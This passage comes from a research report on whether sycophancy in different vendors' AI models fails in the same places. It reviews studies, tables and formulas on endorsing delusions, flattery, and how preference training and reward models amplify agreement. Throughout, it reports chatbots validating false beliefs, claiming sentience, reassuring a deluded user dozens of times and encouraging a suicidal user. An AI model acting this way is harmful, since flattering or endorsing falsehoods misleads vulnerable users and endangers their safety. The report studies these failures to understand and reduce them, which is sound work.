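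The reversal is also weak evidence about the vendors. SycEval's rates ranged only from about 57% for ChatGPT to 62% for Gemini, and it tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, whereas ELEPHANT tested the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Still, Cheng, Yu and colleagues report other mismatches. For example, a small Llama model gives in on facts about twice as often as a large one, but the two score similarly on ELEPHANT. Someone who picks a second assistant because it is firm on facts therefore can't assume that it will be firm about a family quarrel.

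### Advice that leans the user's way

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared models from far more companies, but used standardised messages instead of real posts. They tested 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described one of 30 decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to give a stranger, and the user's leaning. Every decision had two versions with opposite leanings. A Claude model counted the considerations for and against the user's leaning in each reply.

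All 102 models gave more support than opposition on average, with no significant trend since 2024. Although these are only averages, they mean that two people with opposite leanings could each consult assistants from almost any two vendors and expect more support than opposition from both.

Slanted advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make ten of these decisions each, sometimes after chatting with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and sometimes without chatting. The chats moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. About 62% of the considerations in a typical chat supported the user, which left plenty of facts and objections that the user may have overlooked. When the researchers instructed the models to be more sycophantic, that share rose to 77% and the convergence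 almost disappeared.

The experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues seem to point the other way. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. But they were compared with people whose chatbot was instructed to treat the user's conduct as unjustified, rather than with people who used no chatbot, so some of the gap may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Two assistants that both lean towards the user do not necessarily leave the user worse off than no advice would, but the danger is greater when neither mentions what is wrong with the user's idea.

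### The Allan Brooks conversation

In *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, published in The New York Times in August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman described the case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto. Brooks began by asking ChatGPT about the number pi. Over three weeks, the chatbot persuaded him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics, powerful enough to break the encryption that protects the internet. Brooks had no history of delusions. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time it reassured him.

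Brooks eventually described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which he used for work. Unlike the first company's model, Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero, and it explained that chatbots can produce convincing but false stories. He soon stopped believing in the discovery.

The reporters then gave Brooks's conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and had each continue it. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they started.

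Whether Gemini shared ChatGPT's failure depended on what it saw. It rejected the theory when given a fresh description, but joined in the enthusiasm when the conversation already contained pages of enthusiastic replies. This is one reason to seek a second opinion in a new conversation. Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini from the one the reporters tested. One case can't establish how often one model fails when another does, but it shows that the answer can differ between a new conversation and an existing one.

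### Harmful conversations replayed to newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) ran a test like the reporters' on a larger scale. They selected 589 conversation histories, each up to 20 messages long, from more than 390,000 messages in the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Brooks was one of the people who helped them find participants. They looked for 16 chatbot behaviours, most of them harmful, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or attributing grand significance to the user's ideas.

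For each user message, the tested model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 scored the reply for the relevant behaviour. The researchers then discarded it and used the original transcript for the next test, so a model that would have ended the spiral at the third message was still tested on the tenth.

The table gives the share of replies that showed four of the behaviours. The last one is desirable, so a higher figure is better.

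| Source of the replies | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents its sentience | Attributes grand significance | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.4% | 45.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 6.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 33.3% | 37.4% |
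| Qwen3.5-397B (low reasoning) | 19.4% | 26.7% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 49.1% | 37.4% |

Endorsement rates varied widely between vendors, from 1% for GPT-5.4 to 62% for Grok. Grok therefore usually endorsed the delusions that the original chatbot had endorsed, while GPT-5.4 almost never did. The scoring model and GPT-5.4 both come from OpenAI, and models tend to score similar models leniently, but this bias is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

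Models from the same vendor differ almost as much as models from different vendors. Moore and colleagues combine four of the behaviours, including the first two in the table, into a category they call delusional. GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3% on it, the later GPT-4o 50.3% and GPT-5.4 15.6%. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is 34.7 points (95% interval 27.7 to 41.6), and it remains when any one participant is excluded.

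A low rate of endorsing delusions doesn't always mean a model replies well. The small Qwen3.5-9B endorsed delusions in only 9.0% of replies but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7%, so it may seldom help users either.

### Why the rerun is the right baseline

The original transcripts scored 86.2% on the delusional category as a whole, and every tested model scored lower, which is better. This may not reflect progress across the industry, because GPT-4o, which wrote at least 64% of the original replies, also scored much lower, at 50.3%, when Moore and colleagues ran it again.

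Most of that drop probably comes from how the researchers chose the histories. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's delusion half the time, at random, and someone collects only the messages where it did. The endorsement rate in that collection is 100%, but if the same chatbot answers the same messages again, the rate falls to 50%. Another company's model that scored 50% would be just as bad, yet compared with the collected transcripts it would seem to endorse delusions half as often.

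In the rerun, Grok 4.20 scored 70.0% on the delusional category and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.1%. Both failed less often than the original chatbots in the transcripts but more often than GPT-4o did on its second attempt, even though the conversations were picked because the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had failed.

The rerun is an imperfect baseline. The original conversations sometimes used a different version of GPT-4o, and they took place in consumer apps that may have added hidden instructions or memories of earlier chats. For 26% of the original replies, the model is unknown. Moore and colleagues can't say how much of the 36-point drop comes from selection and how much from these differences.

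### What selected histories can't show

The researchers picked histories in which the first chatbot had mostly failed, so the results approximate how often a model fails when the first chatbot also failed. For endorsing delusions, Claude Opus 4.7's rate is about 12%.

Whether 12% means that the failures are correlated depends on how often Claude endorses delusions in replies to an ordinary sample of these people's messages, which nobody has measured. If that rate were also 12%, knowing that the first chatbot had failed would not help predict whether Claude would. If it were only 2%, Claude would be six times as likely to fail where the first chatbot had failed as on the ordinary sample. To measure the rate, researchers would have to replay unselected histories from the same people, including those in which the original chatbot answered sensibly. The full logs presumably contain many such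 histories.

Even within the selected histories, some behaviours are common weak spots. GPT-5.4 talked in metaphysical themes in 41% of the relevant replies and Claude Opus 4.7 in 52%, far above their rates for the other three delusional behaviours. Suppose the two models' failures are independent within each of the four behaviours, and that each behaviour makes up a quarter of the items. Claude would then fail on about 43% of the items that GPT-5.4 fails on, compared with 28% of all items. As in the experiments with scripted pressure, a shared profile is enough to produce correlation. (Talk of metaphysics is also the least clear-cut failure of the four.)

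### The first model's replies as a shared influence

Replays also introduce a common cause of failure that separate conversations wouldn't share. Every tested model read the same earlier replies, many of which had already endorsed the delusion, and the format presented those replies as its own. A model may keep endorsing the delusion to stay consistent. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it may also face a situation it would never have created itself. A model's DelusionEval score is therefore its failure rate when it takes over an existing conversation, and that rate could be much lower if the user had started with that model.

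When Moore and colleagues put 350 more messages from the real conversation in front of each history, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. They then checked whether longer histories had this kind of effect only because they contained more bad replies to imitate. After they controlled for how often the behaviour had already occurred, each additional 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered discouragement of harm by about the same amount. Length itself therefore seems to matter too, at least for GPT-5.4, the only model on which they tried this.

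### Five models and one escalating history

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, varied how much of a conversation they showed the second model. In a conversation with GPT-5 Instant, one of the researchers played "Lee", a withdrawn and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, the chatbot adopted a name, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee record evidence for the simulation.

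The team then tested five models on up to 16 messages, each sent separately with none of this history, the first 50 turns or all of it. In one message Lee wants to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he wants to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and protective behaviour, without knowing which model had written it.

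| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The models fall into two tiers. All the differences between tiers, and none within them, were statistically significant. The split doesn't follow company lines, since OpenAI has a model in each tier, and GPT-5.2 Instant resisted a conversation that its predecessor had helped to create. A user in Lee's position who switched from GPT-4o to Gemini would still have been using a model in the same tier.

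Models in the risky tier didn't all fail in the same way. When Lee hinted at suicide as a kind of liberation, GPT-4o and Grok encouraged him. Gemini argued against it, but confirmed his delusion by appealing to the rules of the simulation. A simple count of joint failures would miss this difference.

The history had opposite effects on the two tiers, drawing some models into a shared failure and helping others recognise it. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it, and Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok started high, at 1.65. GPT-5.2 became safer because it could tell from the earlier messages that Lee was unwell, and it sometimes apologised for the previous replies as if it had written them. Claude's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47.

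This seems to conflict with DelusionEval, where a longer history made GPT-5.4 worse. Possibly, some history helps a cautious model detect the danger, while much more of it makes the model's replies worse. Claude's small decline would fit this explanation, which is only a guess. Nicholls and colleagues used one invented user, Lee, with one history and mostly one reply per test, so the two tiers are well established for Lee but much less so for other users. The tiers are not permanent either. Claude Opus 4 went along with Brooks's conversation in mid-2025, but Opus 4.5 resisted Lee's before the end of the year.

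### Chat apps and programming interfaces

Most of these results come from application programming interfaces (APIs), which let developers send text to a model directly. Ordinary users type into an app or website, where the vendor may add instructions, filters and memory. If those additions differ between vendors, the overlap users encounter may differ from the overlap researchers measure.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API and in the ChatGPT app. It used 56 conversations of 20 turns on topics such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, with another language model playing the user. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 was slightly worse in the app. The two models therefore behaved more alike in the app than through the API. When the researchers retested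 the same API model under the same name two months later, the pattern had reversed, so a similarity between models measured at one time may not hold later.

That audit covered a single vendor. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same posts from ELEPHANT to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both their apps and their APIs. The apps were generally more sycophantic. The largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56, which would raise a 30% rate to about 76%. If most vendors' apps are more approving than their APIs, API studies will tend to understate how often two apps both approve.

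DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on conflicts told from both sides, clearing both parties in 82.3% of cases through the API but only 43% in the app. If another assistant cleared both parties in 40% of cases and its failures were independent of DeepSeek's, the two would fail together in 33% of conflicts through the API and 17% in the apps.

Klem and Peters have released all 57,000 responses, including replies from all four vendors' apps to the same 1,000 posts in which readers blamed the poster. Reddit readers' judgments, rather than an earlier chatbot's failures, determined which posts were included, so this collection avoids the selection problem in DelusionEval. Analysts could count how often two vendors' apps approve of the same poster and compare that with each app's own approval rate. Each app answered every post three times, so analysts could also check whether two vendors' apps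 agree with each other less often than one app agrees with itself.

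## Preference data and reward models as a common cause

Most of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed blamed sycophancy mainly on preference training, which nearly every vendor uses in some form. Preference training is therefore an obvious candidate for a common cause, but it explains correlated failures only if it makes different vendors' models fail on the same claims, not just more often.

### From a rater's choice to an assistant's reply

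Suppose a rater has to choose between a reply that endorses a user's false claim and one that corrects it. The rater may choose the endorsement because it sounds kinder, or because they believe the claim too. The vendor collects many thousands of such choices and trains a reward model to score replies, so that the gap between two replies' scores matches how often raters chose one over the other. The assistant then writes replies to new messages, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Any preference for agreement that the reward model learned therefore also affects how the assistant responds to claims that no rater saw.

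In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this mechanism, which others had already suggested, in real assistants and real preference data. They tested Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. All five praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and sometimes dropped correct answers when the user asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user cut accuracy by up to 27% (for Llama 2), and GPT-4 was affected least. Because the pattern appeared in three vendors' models, the researchers suspected that it came from how such models are trained rather than from a quirk of one system.

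"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences released by Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and a regression used the labels to predict which reply the rater had chosen. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs it hadn't seen, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the chance of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

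Sharma and colleagues ran a harder test on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they generated 4,096 replies endorsing it and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these endorsements above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

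These are worst cases, because an ordinary reply isn't chosen as the best of 4,096 candidates. The hardest misconceptions were the ones that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. If the same plausible claims fool other vendors' raters and reward models, their errors will overlap even if the vendors share nothing.

Some forms of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained against the reward model with reinforcement learning, but other forms decreased when the reward model was used to pick the highest-scoring of several replies from an earlier model. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be the only source.

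### When optimising a reward amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes agreement more common. Let p be the share of a model's replies to some false claim that agree with the user before training. Let r be a reply's reward and β the strength of the training, meaning how far it pursues reward at the cost of moving away from the original model. Then

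change in agreement = p·(1−p)·(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1−p)·m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing replies and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller. Put another way, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a much stronger tendency in the assistant, in either direction. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry, the standard method for fitting a reward model, turns this into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀ = 1.5^β. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training will then agree 27% of the time after weak training (β = 1) and 65% after strong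 training (β = 5). If raters had instead favoured the correction 60% of the time, strong training would have cut agreement to 3%.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. (The two sets of replies came from different instructions, so part of the gap may reflect style.)

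This report's own rough calculation uses these figures to estimate how preference training could change the overlap between two vendors' models. Suppose both models start out agreeing with each false claim 20% of the time, independently of each other. Both then go through the strong training described above, with rewards that favour agreement on 35% of claims and correction on the rest.

| | Each model's failure rate | Joint failure rate | Correlation |
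|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 4% | 0 |
| After training, rewards favour agreement on the same claims | 25% | 15.1% | 0.47 |
| After training, rewards favour agreement on unrelated claims | 25% | 6.2% | 0 |

If the two reward models err on the same claims, the joint failure rate nearly quadruples, even though each model gets only slightly worse. Shapira and colleagues found that three reward models of very different sizes favoured agreement on similar shares of prompts, but they don't report whether these were the same prompts, so their result is compatible with both of the lower rows.

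The formula gives one reason to expect some overlap. The factor p·(1−p) is close to zero when the model is nearly certain, so training hardly affects those claims. In the example, strong training would raise a 0.1% rate of agreement to only about 0.8%. Training does the most damage on claims where the model was already undecided, which fits Huang and Zhang's finding that users sway models most on such questions. Two models that learned the same uncertainties in pretraining would then become sycophantic about the same claims.

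However, two vendors could use the same reward model and still end up with assistants that behave very differently, depending on how strongly each vendor trains with it. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and one in ten is excellent and scores 3. If an assistant agrees 20% of the time before training, weak training (β = 0.5) raises that rate to 23%, because the average agreeing reply scores higher than the average correction. Stronger training (β = 2) instead lowers it to 4%, because it favours the excellent corrections.

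### The same data or the same taste

Several vendors' reward models can come to favour agreement on the same claims in two ways. The vendors may train on the same preference data or hire the same raters, or they may collect separate data from different people who happen to like agreement in the same situations. In the first case, a vendor can escape the common flaw by collecting its own data from new raters, but in the second, the new data will have the same flaw.

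Some public reward models share training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four that were all trained on one public dataset, Skywork. It reports that such models often rely on superficial features of a reply more than the human choices in the data would justify, so a weak bias in one dataset can become a stronger one in every model trained on it. HH-RLHF also connects public and commercial systems, because Anthropic used it as part of the training data for Claude 2's reward model and anyone can download it.

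State-of-the-art reward models may even favour the writing styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because common public preference datasets contain so many of those models' replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which found sycophancy among the reward models' biases, proposes this explanation as plausible but could not verify it.

Preference datasets don't all favor the same kinds of reply, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compared three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowd-workers chose the more helpful reply. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website voted between two models' replies. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four replies. A Gemini model rated how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

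| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on all claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gap is the percentage of choices in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. It is positive in all three datasets, but ties are the most common outcome. Much of the preference for agreement also concerns valid claims, where agreeing is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple story that people generally like flattery and models learn it from them.

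The effect is weak but not negligible. When ties are excluded, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example above, and strong training could amplify that greatly. Because many claims in the data are valid, a reward model might also learn that agreement is good in general, and then reward agreement with false claims too. The researchers examined only the raters' choices and didn't train models on them, so they can't say whether this happens.

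Training on preference data like Chatbot Arena's would teach an assistant to side with users who make invalid claims about morality or relationships, while data like Community Alignment's would have a slight opposite effect. This is evidence against a universal preference for agreement. The effect seems to depend on who the raters are, what they are asked to judge and which conversations they see, all of which a vendor controls.

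Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, since people tend to favour answers that match what they already believe. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), Community Alignment's raters judged replies to their own messages, yet that dataset has the smallest gap of the three. This does not refute the conjecture, which holds everything else equal, because the datasets differ in too many other ways. If people do reward their own beliefs, different vendors' raters could still produce overlapping errors, because they are likely to share popular misconceptions.

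Vendors may also hire raters through the same companies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the 3,603 raters for Community Alignment were recruited through a data-labelling platform and told to follow their own opinions rather than a set of rules. If such a platform sends the same people to several vendors, those vendors share raters even if they share no data. The overlap would matter less if each vendor gave the raters different instructions.

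Researchers could better test the two hypotheses by training separate reward models from one base model on separate datasets, then counting how often the reward models favour agreement with the user on the same prompts. If the overlap remained after they removed all shared data and raters, a common taste among raters would be the more likely explanation. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran this comparison.

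### When AI models do the rating

Vendors can also have a language model choose between replies, usually under written rules. This replaces human raters but doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model judged replies by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Two vendors with different rules could therefore share this flaw if they use the same model as a judge. A vendor's published rules are also a poor guide to what its reward model rewards.

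Grading rules sometimes reward sycophancy themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. For each of 20 such qualities, the researchers then trained one version of a small Llama model under rules that emphasised the quality and another under rules that emphasised its opposite. The first version agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 qualities, averaging 39.9% against 36.9%.

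That is only a 3-point difference, and the researchers had picked those 20 qualities because they seemed likely to produce it. With 20 random qualities, the effect went in both directions. Still, the experiment shows how models could develop common failures without shared data. Several vendors may each decide that an assistant should be supportive and write that down in a way that discourages it from correcting users.

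### Training five models to be warmer

The clearest evidence that one training choice can affect several model families comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026). They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer tone without changing the content. They then trained two Llama models, a Mistral, a Qwen and GPT-4o itself to imitate the rewritten replies.

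All five models became less accurate. The chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average across questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. Of the emotions tested, sadness had the largest effect. Apart from the smallest Llama, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a vendor that relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

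As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The retrained models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Retraining itself therefore didn't cause the damage, although warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

All five models learned from the same rewritten replies, so the main experiment resembles vendors sharing data more than vendors sharing a preference for friendly assistants. In a second experiment, the researchers instructed three models to be warmer, without any training, and accuracy often fell, though by less and not as consistently as in the main experiment. A shared preference for friendly assistants might therefore be enough to push vendors' models in the same direction.

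The effect on correlation may be tiny, though. Suppose two models each fail on 20% of questions, independently, and warmth training raises both failure rates by 6.8 points on neutral questions, as it did in the study, and by 12.1 points when the user is both emotional and mistaken. If half the questions are of each kind, the joint failure rate rises from 4% to 8.7%, but the correlation between the models' failures stays below 0.01 (author's calculation). Almost all the extra joint failures occur because each model fails more often. The correlation could be larger if warmth makes different models fail on the same individual questions, but the published averages don't show whether it does.

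### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A vendor's own changes can also make its assistant sycophantic. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the incident in unusual detail.

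The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

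OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. They included no test specifically for sycophancy, the other tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

Any vendor with a popular app can collect users' ratings and train on them, and any vendor that tests an update by asking whether users like it may approve a sycophantic update. Only the combination of rewards and the date were specific to OpenAI. Suppose ChatGPT's failure rate had doubled from 20% to 40% that week, while another vendor's assistant stayed at 20% and so still corrected users four times in five. If their failures were independent, the joint failure rate would have doubled from 4% to 8% without any correlation.

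### What vendors do not disclose

It is hard to say how much any two commercial assistants have in common, because vendors don't publish enough about their training. Ibrahim and colleagues write that commercial post-training practices vary and "remain opaque". Shapira and colleagues tested only public reward models and note that deployed systems often use much larger, sometimes proprietary ones. Even in its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI leaves out the weight of each reward, the datasets behind the main signal and the instructions given to raters.

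To tell whether commercial assistants share sycophantic failures because of shared preference data or because different raters have similar preferences, outsiders would need to know which public datasets each vendor uses, which companies supply its raters, what those raters are told, and which models do any automated rating. They would also need the reward models, or at least their scores on a common set of prompts. With the scores alone, they could count how often two vendors' reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with the same false claims, without learning anything about the underlying data.

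### Vendors' own training against sycophancy

Sycophancy varies widely between different vendors' assistants, which suggests that a common taste among raters does not settle how assistants behave. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured inappropriate agreement in 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, and found rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. The model with the lowest rate can fail together with any other on at most 0.18% of those prompts, whatever data they share. Parikh's test under repeated pressure also found wide gaps between vendors.

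Targeted training plausibly explains the low rates, but these comparisons don't prove it. More capable models also tend to give in less, and the researchers didn't test what caused the differences. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training to explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy, and GPT-5.4 later endorsed far fewer delusions than GPT-4o in DelusionEval. That is consistent with the training having worked, but much else changed between the two models.

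Experiments show that such training can work. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a stronger penalty on sycophancy made three models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user liked it, including for kinds of text that hadn't appeared in training. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias in a reward model can cause training to push models towards others instead. It lists sycophantic agreement alongside long replies, overconfidence and several other traits that reward models score too highly.

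Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic:

penalty = (1/β)·ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀

In the example with 60–40 raters, a penalty of 0.41 exactly cancels the raters' preference, and the model still agrees with 20% of false claims, as before. In practice, the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false claim, which is difficult when the agreement is implied. Even a perfect penalty would not reduce that 20%, or any overlap that two vendors' models already had before preference training.

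## Shared training text, distillation and internal mechanisms as common causes

Any overlap in sycophantic failures that two models had before preference training must have another cause, possibly the text they both learned from. Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which might pass sycophancy from one family to another. Models from different vendors may also process a user's false claim in similar ways internally.

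### Overlapping pretraining text

Many vendors train their models on the same archive, a free collection of more than 300 billion web pages maintained by the non-profit Common Crawl. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes it as a foundation for training most language models. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi were all trained on parts of it, and that GPT, Llama and PaLM were also trained on Wikipedia and books.

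The overlap between two training collections depends on how each team filters the archive. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found that the public collections C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic, while ArabicWeb24 and CulturaX share only 0.41 billion. The overlap can also be lopsided. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that 58% of C4's Tamil text also appears in CulturaX, but only 7% of CulturaX's Tamil text appears in C4. Outsiders can't measure this overlap for most commercial models. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 30 models and found openly licensed training data for only four.

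Shared training pages matter most for rare errors. If two vendors each keep 10% of the web's pages, an error that appears on a single page ends up in both collections 1% of the time when they choose independently and 10% of the time when they use the same filter. But a misconception repeated on 1,000 pages will almost certainly be in both collections either way.

The nonexistent technique "vegetative electron microscopy" is an example of a rare error. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology concluded that the term probably reached GPT-3 through Common Crawl, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*. Older models didn't produce it, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 later did. Other errors are widespread, including popular medical myths such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched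 public training collections for 12 disputed medical associations and found that a non-negligible share of the documents supported the disputed claims, and that models can repeat them.

Models may also retain popular misconceptions because people state them in the same way. People who misremember a date give many different dates, whereas people who think antibiotics cure influenza make the same claim. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that consistent misinformation can be harder for a model to filter out than varied errors. Its experiments used only small models and mathematical text, but if the result holds more widely, it would help explain why models so often choose the same wrong answer.

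In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on documents containing the same planted falsehood. The models then gave the planted answer to between 95.8% and 100% of direct questions, so shared text is enough to produce a shared error, at least when exposure is heavy. But when the models had to use the planted claim to choose a card in a game, they followed it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matched truthful training. Two assistants that state the same misconception might therefore still give different advice on a decision that depends on it.

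Models can also make errors that don't appear in their training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that pretraining would produce errors even from error-free text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *HALoGEN* (2025) searched public training collections for the sources of invented answers. About 72% of the software packages that one model made up appeared there, but invented meetings between historical figures rarely had any basis in the collections.

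Gaps in the training text also affect sycophancy, because users sway models most on questions where the models are uncertain. If a fact appears only once in each of two models' training text, both may be uncertain about it, and a user who asserts a falsehood gives them the same wrong answer to adopt.

It is less clear that choosing a model trained on different text would help much. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the closest controlled experiment, found that small models' failures on a safety test correlated at 0.984 when the models came from the same pretraining run, 0.811 when they came from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data also differed. Sharing data therefore raised the correlation by only about 0.03. But all the models had the same architecture and similar safety training, which may have kept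 even the lowest correlation high. The test also did not measure factual errors or sycophancy.

### Sycophancy passed on through neutral preference data

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a documented case. Its preference data includes 125,000 pairs of replies in which Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. For another 125,000 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected replies from those written by a pool of 23 open models.

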